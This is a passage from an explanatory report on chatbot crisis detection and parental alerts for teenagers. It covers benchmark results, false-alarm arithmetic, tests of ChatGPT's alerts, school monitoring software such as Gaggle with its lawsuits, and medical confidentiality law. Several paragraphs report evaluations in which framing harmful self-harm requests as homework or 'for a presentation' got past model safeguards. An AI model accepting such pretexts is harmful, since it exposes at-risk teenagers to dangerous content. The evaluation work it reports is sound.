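Models have more trouble when a crisis emerges gradually. Byun and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn Reddit posts into 600 conversations of about 15 turns each. Clinicians marked the first ambiguous hint of a crisis and the point at which its type became clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at naming the right crisis at exactly the right turn, with an F1 score of 0.57, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.49. They scored 0.70 and 0.67 when they only had to identify what had come up somewhere in the conversation. Training on artificial conversations raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.44 to 0.51 on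 the first task.

The harder task applies a stricter standard than a parent would. In one example, a user says that a friend has bandaged "all my cuts". Five of six models reported self-harm at that point, which the researchers counted as an error because the user had not yet said how the cuts came about. Most parents would want to know anyway. A clearer failure is "I'm officially 100 days clean today", which the clinicians read as a hint of a past crisis and all six models ignored. All six also treated a case of domestic abuse as over because the user described it in the past tense, while the clinicians thought it was still going on. A counsellor who read that the user "was abused by a former partner" might not ask whether she was still in danger.

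*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on 106 situations involving people aged 13 to 17, which twelve clinicians helped to design. One language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations, and another marked the chatbots' replies. The researchers ran each situation with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But with or without it, the chatbots failed 52% of the time on indirect signs of suicide risk, and their failure rate on self-harm stayed close to 75%.

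Mock and colleagues tested what the chatbot said to the teenager, not whether anyone told a parent, so these figures do not mean that half of all alerts would fail to go out. A chatbot can recognise a danger and still give a poor answer. The chatbot also failed a situation if it went wrong in any one of several versions of it. The language model that marked the replies agreed only moderately with clinicians on those where a criterion applied.

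At the start of a conversation, the chatbots' written reasoning identified an important warning sign as a safety concern 69% of the time. It mentioned the sign without connecting it to any danger 30% of the time, and left it out 1% of the time. The models therefore failed to recognize why the sign mattered more often than they overlooked it. After the teenager had fully explained the situation, recognition rose to 89%. A separate system that only looks for danger would probably miss less, because it wouldn't also be trying to help with the original question.

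### Stories, jokes and slang

None of these studies measured how often a teenager's fiction sets off a false alarm. A model that can see the assignment should usually recognise Dana's story as homework. If she pastes only the narrator's monologue and asks whether it sounds realistic, the model has much less evidence that it is fiction.

A model shouldn't ignore everything that looks like homework, because people can use homework to hide what they really want. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the full version of the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment, includes an invented 13-year-old called Priya, who asks for help hurting herself. When ChatGPT redirects her, she says it is for a school project and later pretends to be asking about cooking. Some models accept excuses like this too easily. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to questions about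 suicide and self-harm, the share of harmful answers from the chatbot Kimi K2 rose from 12.7% to 58.1%, while GPT-5.2's fell slightly, from 29% to 23%.

Jokes can also mislead a model. "This maths test is going to kill me" is almost always harmless, and "I'm dead" often means that something was funny. But a teenager may also joke to test the reaction before saying something serious. A friend who knows her can often tell which it is. A system might learn her sense of humour from months of chats, but it would have to keep a lot of information about her to do so.

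Some users write in a private code. One Ash user had explained a system of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later sent only the colours and symbols, the safety classifier didn't flag the message. A classifier that reads only the latest message can't interpret such a code, though a language model that can see the earlier explanation might. Ordinary abbreviations also cause problems. One of the three conversations about self-harm in which Ash failed to offer crisis help ended with an ambiguous "SH".

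There is less evidence on dialect. Mock and colleagues leave other languages, and young people from marginalised groups, to future research. The failure rates they report may therefore not hold for young people who write in African American English or switch between Spanish and English mid-sentence. A system that has seen little of such writing could make more errors in both directions.

Questions about a friend are hard to interpret even when the wording is clear. If Dana writes "my friend says she wants to die, what do I do?", she may be telling the truth or describing herself. If she is telling the truth, an alert about Dana would be a false alarm and would go to her mother instead of her friend's, but sending nothing would be a mistake if she means herself. Asking her a follow-up question would probably do more good than any further analysis of the sentence.

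A written summary can also introduce errors. A model might turn "hasn't slept properly since" into "suffers from insomnia", or leave out that a dark passage came from a story. Across more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, its safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could reflect small slips in many summaries or serious errors in a few, and the serious errors would be much worse for a family.

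### Why most alerts can be wrong

The share of alerts that are correct, or positive predictive value, depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all users who get a correct alert. The denominator adds the share who get a false alarm.

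If 500 of 100,000 teenagers (0.5%) are at risk, a system with 80% sensitivity identifies 400 of them and misses 100. With 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500, or 995 teenagers. Only 400 of its 1,395 alerts (29%) are correct, so any given alert is probably wrong. A parent who gets one should still take it seriously, because a flagged teenager is far more likely to be at risk than the average teenager.

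Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to about 100 and increases the share of alerts that are correct to 80%. A human reviewer can have a similar effect. The table shows the results if the reviewer rejects 90% of false alarms but also 5% of correct alerts.

| System | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% specificity | 400 | 995 | 100 | 29% |
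| 99% specificity, with a reviewer | 380 | about 100 | 120 | 79% |
| 99.9% specificity | 400 | about 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 99.9% specificity, with a reviewer | 380 | about 10 | 120 | 97% |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic. A company that raises the threshold to improve specificity will usually catch fewer real cases, so sensitivity wouldn't stay at 80%. The reviewer may also help less than the table shows. A pasted monologue that fools the software could fool a person who sees nothing else. At 99% specificity, the reviewer has to read nearly 1,400 cases, many of them upsetting, for every 100,000 teenagers, and might start to hurry.

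The share of users in danger may be lower than 0.5%, at least in a single week. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, the first system in the table would produce 120 correct alerts and about 1,000 false alarms, so only 11% of its alerts would be correct. With 99.9% specificity, about 55% would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing the task to testing for a rare disease.

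OpenAI's estimate is a rough guide to the base rate among teenagers. It covers users of all ages, and the company calls it an initial analysis that may change. It counts people who showed explicit signs, so it leaves out those who hid their intentions and may include some who were never in danger.

The Ash audit suggests that the problem doesn't come only from pessimistic assumptions. Its language model flagged 11 of the 600 randomly chosen conversations, and six of those flags (55%) were correct. The model had perfect sensitivity on the sample and 99.2% specificity, and the base rate was 1%. With the same accuracy and a base rate of 0.15%, only about 15% of flags would be correct. The researchers accepted false alarms on purpose because clinicians were going to read the flagged conversations anyway. The same setting would be a poor choice for a system that messages parents directly.

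Doctors have an even harder task when they try to predict who will die by suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models. Many looked accurate overall, but for most of those that predicted deaths, 1% or fewer of the people flagged later died by suicide. A chatbot company has an easier task, since it only needs to notice that someone is talking about suicide now. But it would be a mistake to read a safety alert as a prediction that the child will attempt suicide.

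False alarms also add up over time. Suppose a system with 99% specificity checks every teenager once a week for 40 weeks, roughly a school year. If each week's errors are independent, about a third of the teenagers who are never at risk would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%). With 99.9% specificity, about 4% would be.

Real errors probably aren't independent. A boy who writes horror stories in October will most likely still be writing them in March, and the system may flag him each time. In the extreme case, the same 1% of safe teenagers would get every false alarm. The actual share who get at least one is probably between 1% and a third. Fewer families would then have a false alarm than if errors were independent, but some would have dozens, and their parents would soon learn to ignore the alerts, including any that were correct.

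### Do ChatGPT's alerts go out?

Recent tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts produced very few alerts of any kind. In the autumn of 2026, Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen new free accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They then played four characters in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the parents' accounts received no alerts, even though every conversation included explicit statements about the crisis.

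The testers did get four alerts from accounts they had used for weeks. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, they sent 990 prompts from the linked account of an invented 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of these called for crisis resources. The testers received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for crisis resources, and again got two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of the testing on that subject, but neither gave the time of the conversation. The testers kept writing about the same dangers and received no more alerts.

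Common Sense Media concludes that ChatGPT's alerts to parents seem to depend on how much sensitive material an account has built up, not on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could write about suicide for the first time without her mother getting an alert.

OpenAI disputes the test. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). An OpenAI representative said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that linking accounts can take several hours because the company checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once the accounts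 are linked.

This is a serious objection to the test of new accounts. Common Sense Media rechecked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI says it needs, and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group. If only two or three had been linked for long enough, the evidence that new accounts get no alerts would be weak.

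But the delay in linking can't explain why an alert on the older account took three days. OpenAI has become faster at sending alerts since then, if the two after the launch are typical. In a test the previous November, alerts took 24 hours or more, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

The claim about account history is plausible but unproven. The new accounts were on ChatGPT's free plan, while those that produced alerts were paid, so the length of their history was not the only difference. The testers also moved through a dozen or more conditions in a few weeks, and one of OpenAI's reviewers might have noticed that this didn't look like a real child's account.

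Each alert is about a child rather than a prompt, so two alerts for 251 serious prompts do not mean that the system missed 249 cases. One good alert might be enough to get a parent's attention. It is more worrying that no further alerts came as the danger continued, because a mother who had talked to her daughter after the first alert might think things had improved.

The testers were looking for missed cases, so they can't say how often ordinary teenagers set off false alarms, but OpenAI could. One expert Engadget interviewed wanted the company to disclose how many chats it flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each case. If OpenAI also asked parents afterwards whether the alert had been right, it could calculate the share of alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value).

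## What happened when schools monitored students' writing?

Student monitoring software has helped counsellors reach some students who were in trouble and had told nobody. Many students have also been called to the office over homework and jokes that the software flagged, and at least one was jailed. Nobody has yet shown that the software reduces suicide or violence.

### From a scan to a phone call

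Gaggle, one of the best-known programs, scans what students write and search for 24 hours a day on school laptops, and on their own devices whenever they are logged in to their school accounts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that an algorithm looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence and sends a screenshot to a Gaggle employee. If the employee thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school staff, and in rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

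Its competitors work in much the same way. NBCC (2025), the American board that certifies counsellors, describes Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Securly, Lightspeed and ManagedMethods together as tools that scan for keywords or patterns of behaviour linked to self-harm or violence and alert staff chosen by the school. Some also show the student a pop-up with mental health resources, so the student is offered help before any adult has read the alert.

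The programs differ in how much they read and who checks the results. In Lawrence, Kansas, ManagedMethods covers only Google Docs, Gmail and Drive, and looks for self-harm, violence and indecent images, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. The school district in Marana, Arizona, uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly. EFF, a digital rights group that has filed a brief in a lawsuit there, says the three can monitor almost everything students do on their laptops, including unsent email drafts. In a Teen Vogue article republished by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lightspeed said trained people help its AI keep false alarms down.

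Nearly half of American schoolchildren may be subject to software like this, according to a New York Times estimate that the Knight Institute cites. Gaggle covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts, and more than 7,000 schools or districts used GoGuardian's products in 2021.

### Lawrence and Vancouver

The companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts that had to release records. The Lawrence school district began using Gaggle in November 2023. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports the Associated Press's analysis of the district's data. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

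That leaves a little over 400 alerts in which officials saw a problem, so the positive predictive value was not much more than a third. It was probably lower for serious danger, because Gaggle also flagged things like suspected nudity. District officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, it found some students who badly needed help, but it flagged many more who didn't.

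If Gaggle followed its usual process in Lawrence, its employees had already reviewed these alerts and thought they might be serious. This review is supposed to remove most false alarms. One Lawrence student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alarms.

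In the Vancouver school district in Washington state, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, it issued alerts about roughly one in four students. Arts students may be more troubled than others, but they also write more stories and poems, which alone could explain much of the difference.

The software flagged more than 1,000 documents in Vancouver for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. Some were plainly serious, such as an email in which a student threatened suicide to someone who didn't return their love. Others were false alarms, including an essay about the importance of consent. Bryan and Lurye don't give a count of each, so Vancouver's false alarm rate is unknown. Neither district's figures include missed cases. To count those, someone would have to assess students the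 software didn't flag.

The reporters could describe the documents because the district accidentally released them. They had asked only what type of content set off alerts, but the records included links to Gaggle's screenshots, which had no password protection. Anyone with the links could open almost 3,500 sensitive documents that still had students' names on them. Gaggle has since changed its system so that a screenshot requires a login after 72 hours. It allows access without a login until then so that staff who get an alert on their phones at night can respond quickly. This is a reasonable aim, but the change doesn't protect a student whose diary entry leaks in the first three days.

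A safety alert can create a file about a student that lasts long after the emergency. In Vancouver, the files covered depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders. At least six may have revealed to staff that a student was gay, transgender or struggling with gender identity.

### Jokes, stories and police

In August 2023, a 13-year-old at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote that they would kill all the Mexicans. The message set off the school's monitoring software, and she was under arrest before the morning was over. Her family says officers interrogated and strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight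 weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and an evaluation by a psychologist.

Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment". He has a point, since Gaggle itself made no arrests, but Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring that any threat of mass violence against a school be reported to the police immediately. A company that sells alerts to schools in a state with such a law can expect some alerts to lead to arrests, even if it doesn't intend them to.

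Police also get involved when students seem to be a danger only to themselves. In Polk County, Florida, officers said at public meetings that the district's safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. In 72 cases, about one in seven, the alerts led authorities to use the Baker Act, a state law that lets them send people for a mental health evaluation against their will. The total doesn't separate students who may have been close to suicide from those who may have written something that looked worse than it was. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

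At a school in West Palm Beach, also in Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Alexa Manganiotis, 16, heard about it while interviewing the teacher for the school paper. She said that Lightspeed's software caught the message and that the students "were taken away like five minutes later".

More often, a flagged student is sent to the principal's office. Bryn Foster, a student at Vancouver's arts school, had to go there after she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told reporters she was glad the school was being safe but thought "it can be a bit much". In Lawrence, Gaggle deleted photography students' work from their school accounts after wrongly detecting nudity in it, and the students could show the mistake only because they had copies on their own devices. In their lawsuit, the students also say that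 administrators made one girl describe every image in her art portfolio, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

These are the cases that reporters and lawyers found, so they are probably worse than the typical alert. But they show the harm a false alarm can do when the recipient has the power to punish. A school can't undo an arrest as easily as a mother can apologise for misreading her daughter's short story.

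### What the surveys found

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights, has asked students, parents and teachers about monitoring almost every year since 2020. For *Hidden Harms* (2022), it surveyed 1,008 teachers, 1,606 parents and 860 high school students online in May and June 2022, though only 400 of the students answered the questions about monitoring. Of the teachers, 89% said their school monitored students' activity.

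The students at monitored schools answered a question that began "Which, if any, of the following have happened to you or another student". The table gives the answers of the 78 who identified as LGBTQ+ and the 259 who did not.

| What happened because of monitoring | LGBTQ+ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Someone LGBTQ+ was outed | 29% | 9% |
| Someone got in trouble over a website or something they wrote | 56% | 44% |
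| A counsellor or other adult contacted someone about their mental health | 46% | 30% |
| A police officer or other adult contacted someone about a possible crime | 31% | 19% |

Overall, 13% of students reported an outing, but the share of students outed by software could be far lower, because many students could know about the same case. The question about police also covers any "other adult", so a student who answered "yes" might have meant a worried teacher. With only 78 LGBTQ+ students in the sample, the true share reporting an outing in that group could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Even 19% would be well above the 9% for other students, though LGBTQ+ students may simply be more likely to hear when a friend is outed.

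Of teachers at schools with monitoring, 44% said that law enforcement had contacted a student because of something the software flagged. A school might buy the software to prevent suicide, but teachers reported that schools use it more for discipline than for help. While 78% said it had flagged students for breaking rules, 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker.

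The staff who deal with alerts are often unprepared for them. At monitored schools, 65% of teachers said they were responsible for following up on at least one kind of alert, but only 31% had received guidance on using the system. Among teachers whose schools monitor outside school hours, 37% said that alerts at those times go to a public safety agency such as the local police. At night, a message that a teacher would read as a bad joke may therefore go to an officer who has never met the student.

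About half of students also say they aren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they know their school is monitoring them, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. The share was more than six in ten among students with a learning difference or physical disability. Students who dislike being watched may still write what they intended, but some do hold back. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, told Bryan and Lurye that after she learned about Gaggle, she stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

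Yet in 2022, around seven in ten parents and students were comfortable with monitoring as a way to find students at risk of self-harm or in another mental health crisis, and only 29% of students said it was unfair for schools to monitor school-provided devices. Education Week (2023) reports that the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 63% of both parents and students in the 2021–22 school year to 55% of parents and 52% of students a year later.

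The most recent survey suggests that some schools are going beyond alerts. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* surveyed 1,030 high school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents between June and August 2025. A fifth of the teachers said their school or district analyses student data to predict which students are more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence, and 68% of parents were concerned about this. An alert flags something a student wrote, but a prediction like this describes what the student is like, which makes it much closer to a psychological profile.

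### Have the alerts saved lives?

People who work with the alerts often believe they help students. A Vancouver counsellor, speaking anonymously, gets three or four alerts a month and said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of the cases. "A lot of times, families don't know," the counsellor said. In another district, near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them through Gaggle. Susan Enfield, the district's former superintendent, described this as the student's way of asking for help.

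Some staff value even mistaken alerts. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said an alert lets her build a relationship with a student she might not otherwise have met. That may well be true for a kind counsellor with time to talk, but it's less convincing as a defence of the software, because a school could arrange such meetings without reading students' private writing. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, which Bryan and Lurye compare to the cost of one extra counsellor.

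Companies in the industry claim to have saved thousands of students' lives, according to the Knight Institute, but no independent research supports this. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Bryan and Lurye, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks and concluded that nobody had comprehensively examined how these programs affect suicide prevention. So the study doesn't support the critics' strongest claims either. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, said that more alerts won't prevent suicides at a school with too few counsellors to respond to them.

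NBCC cites a review in which AI tools were between 72% and 93% effective at identifying suicide risk. Those tools analysed social media and health records, so the figures are weak evidence of how well software can detect risk in school essays. Students identified as at risk also still need help to keep them safe.

To test whether monitoring saves lives, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. Most students who write about suicide survive without any alert, so a student's survival after a serious alert and a conversation is encouraging but doesn't show that the alert saved them. The fairest test would be to choose at random which schools get the software first and compare them with schools still waiting. If districts refused, researchers could compare districts that adopted the software in different years.

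Even then, suicide is so rare that the test would have to be huge. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 students die by suicide each year and that monitoring prevents a fifth of those deaths. Researchers would need to follow roughly 3.5 million monitored students and as many unmonitored ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A district of Vancouver's size, with about 22,000 students, would expect about two deaths a year, so a year without any would be weak evidence that the software worked.

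Suicide attempts and emergency hospital visits are more common than deaths, so researchers could get an answer sooner by counting those. They would also need clinicians to assess a random sample of students with and without alerts, which would reveal false alarms and missed cases. And they would have to count the students who were arrested, suspended or outed because of the monitoring, since a program could prevent some deaths and still do a lot of damage. Gaggle's customers could provide enough students for such a study, but companies keep most of the data to themselves. Owasso's school officials told reporters that they don't track whether the software works, though they believe it has saved lives.

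### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students, several of them student journalists, sued the Lawrence district in federal court in August 2025. They argue that scanning every student's files without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and that flagging and removing their work violates their First Amendment right to free speech. They also allege that Gaggle intercepted students' emails asking teachers or counsellors for mental health help before the emails arrived, which would have delayed the kind of conversation the software is meant to start.

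The district agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from monitoring so that they could protect their sources, but the students say it never honoured the agreement. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring*, the deputy superintendent also refused a parent's request to opt a child out, saying that state and federal law required the district to monitor its devices.

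During the suit, the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods without a public announcement or a school board vote. The superintendent said the change saved about $38,700 a year. In October 2025, the district asked the judge to dismiss the case partly because it no longer used Gaggle, but it didn't tell the court that it had bought a similar program, as Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

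Judge Kathryn Vratil did not accept the argument. In a ruling in the spring of 2026, she wrote that apart from the switch, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior". She let the claims under both amendments proceed against the district, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She also removed the school board and two administrators from the case. She ruled that students who had already graduated could not ask the court to stop the monitoring, because the district no longer monitors them.

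The students have won the part of the dispute about public records. They had asked for records about the change of software, and the district took months to respond. Vratil found that the district had broken the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith. In July 2026 she ordered it to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. She has not yet decided whether the monitoring is constitutional. A jury trial is due in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

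### The Marana lawsuit

The Marana case concerns the punishment of a boy known in court papers as N.M. He was at home with his mother before school, drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed several jokes and deleted each one. In the last, he wrote that he would "SHOOT UP DA SKOOL" if he didn't get a better grade, and he read it aloud to his mother in a silly voice. He never sent the email, but Gaggle sent the school a screenshot of the draft, and the principal phoned within an hour.

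According to the family's complaint, quoted in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, N.M.'s mother explained that it was a joke, but the school suspended him for ten days and later extended the suspension to 45. The complaint also gives reasons to doubt that the school was frightened. Arizona Agenda's *Keyboard crime and punishment* reports that the school didn't lock down or evacuate the building, that it let N.M. come in to take a standardised test, and that nobody asked him about access to guns when he returned.

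The software's mistake was understandable, since the words were a threat if taken literally. The school's response is harder to defend, because the principal set aside the account of a witness who had been in the room, which is better evidence than most recipients of an alert get.

The legal dispute is over whether N.M.'s joke counts as on-campus speech. In *Mahanoy v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court held that schools have less power over what students say off campus. The district argues that N.M.'s draft was "on campus" speech because he used a school laptop and account, even though he was at home. EFF replies that under such a rule, students who can't afford their own laptop would have nowhere private to write. Dunn (2026) wrote in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* that the case was still pending in September 2026. Dunn thinks N.M. has a strong case, and points out that by deleting a bad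 joke, he showed the self-control that schools want to teach.

If the court rules for the district, a school could treat whatever pupils tell its chatbot at home as said on campus. The ruling would matter much less for a private ChatGPT account on a family computer. The constitutional limits in both lawsuits apply to public schools, not to a private company that decides on its own to write to a parent.

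### When the chatbot is also the monitor

Gaggle scans what students write to other people or to themselves. Some of the documents in Vancouver were excerpts from role-play with AI chatbots, so school software already scans some conversations with chatbots. Unlike that software, a chatbot that reports its own user also takes part in the conversation.

Some false alarms should be easier to avoid with a chatbot. Gaggle's reviewer sees a screenshot and can't ask the student anything, but if Dana pastes her short story into a chatbot, it can ask whether the story is for school and how she herself is feeling. A chatbot also normally receives only what the user sends, so it wouldn't receive a joke that was typed and then deleted, like N.M.'s.

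A chatbot can also draw out the things it reports. It might ask Dana how long she has felt this way, and she might answer because it seemed to care. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised students confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. Gaggle then alerted officials to something private one student had written, and a classmate said the student was "blindsided". The district dropped the software in 2023, even though most staff had said in surveys that it was helpful. In that case, the teacher invited the student to confide and separate software reported it. A chatbot would do both, and Dana might reasonably feel that it had tricked her.

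The harms would also differ, because most of the harm in schools came from recipients who could suspend students or call the police. The schools' experience is therefore a better guide to chatbots that report to schools than to ChatGPT's alerts, which go to parents. Parents are unlikely to have their child arrested over a joke. The risk of outing a gay child carries over more directly, and may be worse with parents because they live with the child. In Durham, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family.

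Students can also avoid monitoring. The Vancouver counsellor said that they "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". A student who needs a school laptop for her essays will still write some things on it, but if she stops trusting a chatbot, she can quickly switch to another, perhaps one that doesn't alert anyone.

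## How do doctors decide what to tell an adolescent's parents?

Doctors usually promise a teenager privacy, explain its limits before the teenager tells them anything, and tell a parent if they think there is a serious danger. But parents often have a legal right to the medical record, and several American states have recently strengthened that right.

### A promise with limits

Conditional confidentiality begins when the doctor asks the parent to leave the room. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) recommends that doctors spend time alone with adolescents at every visit. If doctors did this only with patients who seemed troubled, being asked to leave would alarm parents.

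The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Adolescent Confidentiality and Privacy* also advises telling both patient and family, in early adolescence, when a doctor may break confidentiality. Its examples are a threat to oneself or others, abuse or neglect, and certain infections, which doctors report only to the health department. A doctor might say to Dana, "This stays between us unless I think you or someone else is in serious danger." Dana can then decide what to say. She might feel tricked if she heard about the exception only after describing self-harm.

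Deciding whether a danger is serious takes judgement. The same guidance lists self-harm alongside imminent danger as a reason to break confidentiality. But self-harm can range from a girl scratching her arm once after an argument to a boy cutting himself every night, and two careful doctors might disagree about whether to tell the girl's parents. If a patient threatens someone else, the doctor may also have a duty to warn that person.

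The doctor should normally talk to the patient before telling a parent. The Society for Adolescent Medicine's *Confidential Health Care for Adolescents* (2004) recommends planning with the adolescent how to involve the parents. Dana might prefer to tell her mother herself, with the doctor beside her. Her mother may need to know to lock up the tablets, but not which friends started the group chat. In *A Matter of Trust*, a study of young people in treatment for mental disorders, participants accepted that clinicians couldn't keep everything private, but they could still feel betrayed, hurt or angry when someone passed on information without their consent.

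The case for confidentiality is mainly practical. The Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine has warned that without it, some adolescents will go without care. The Society's *Confidential Healthcare for Adolescent Minors and Young Adults* (2025) again calls confidentiality essential for mental health, substance use and sexual health, and asks families as well as doctors to protect it.

### Who has a legal right to know?

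A parent normally consents to a child's treatment, but American states let minors consent to some kinds of care on their own. Most let them consent to care for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Most States Provide Minors Autonomy to Consent to STI/HIV Services* (2026). Many also let them consent to contraception, substance use treatment or mental health care, at ages that vary by state. In Michigan, a 14-year-old can get some outpatient mental health care without her parents' knowledge but needs their permission for antidepressants, according to Erb's *Do Michigan parents have a right to see everything* (2026).

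HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, settles who can see the records. It usually treats a parent as the child's "personal representative", who can read the record in the child's place. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025) lists three exceptions:

- The minor consented to the care, and the law didn't require a parent's consent.
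- A court, or someone a court appointed, directed the care.
- The parent agreed that the child and the clinician could have a confidential relationship.

An exception to parents' access covers only the care that qualifies for it. If a 16-year-old lawfully gets treatment for an infection on her own, her doctor may be able to withhold that part of the record from her parents, but not the part about her broken wrist. Even then, state law can give parents access or forbid it. According to guidance from the federal health department (HHS), the clinician may decide whether to give parents access if state law doesn't address it.

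Clinicians can also refuse a parent access if they reasonably believe that the parent may have abused the child or that access could endanger the child. They must decide this for each patient, so a clinic can't assume that all parents of depressed teenagers are dangerous.

The third exception resembles linking to a teenager's ChatGPT account, where the parent agrees to receive alerts without seeing the messages. A family can make this arrangement without anyone deciding whether the teenager is mature enough for privacy.

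English law takes an adolescent's maturity into account. In 1980, the British health department advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, sued to have the advice declared unlawful. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. Doctors now call such a child "Gillick competent".

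Lord Fraser gave narrower conditions for contraception, now known as the Fraser guidelines. The doctor must be satisfied that the girl understands the advice, that the doctor can't persuade her to tell her parents or let the doctor tell them, and that she is very likely to have sex with or without contraception. Her physical or mental health must also be likely to suffer without it, and her best interests must require the doctor to act without her parents' consent. A doctor who follows the guidelines therefore tries to involve the parents before agreeing to leave them out. In 2006, the High Court applied similar reasoning to confidential advice about abortion.

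Competence depends on the decision as well as the child. A 14-year-old may understand what it means to see a counsellor but not what it means to refuse an operation. Chatbot companies use age instead, which is much easier for software to apply, so a thoughtful 17-year-old and an impulsive 13-year-old are subject to the same system.

### States that let parents see more

Supporters of wider access argue that parents can't look after a child whose treatment they know nothing about. In *A Parent's Right to Know*, state representative Michele Reneau describes a Tennessee mother whose 16-year-old daughter was receiving mental health treatment. The facility refused to tell the mother anything, and a court ruled that the treatment decisions were the daughter's to make. Reneau points out that parents still have to manage medicines, watch for side effects and arrange follow-up care.

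This is a strong argument for telling parents about prescriptions but a weaker one for showing them what a child said in therapy. Tennessee's legislators eventually made roughly the same distinction. Reneau's original bill would have opened all mental health treatment records to parents. The Senate's amendment to the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 259* (2026) lets parents see prescriptions, diagnoses, treatment recommendations and discharge summaries, but the "rehabilitation records" they can read exclude notes, statements and communications that originate from the patient.

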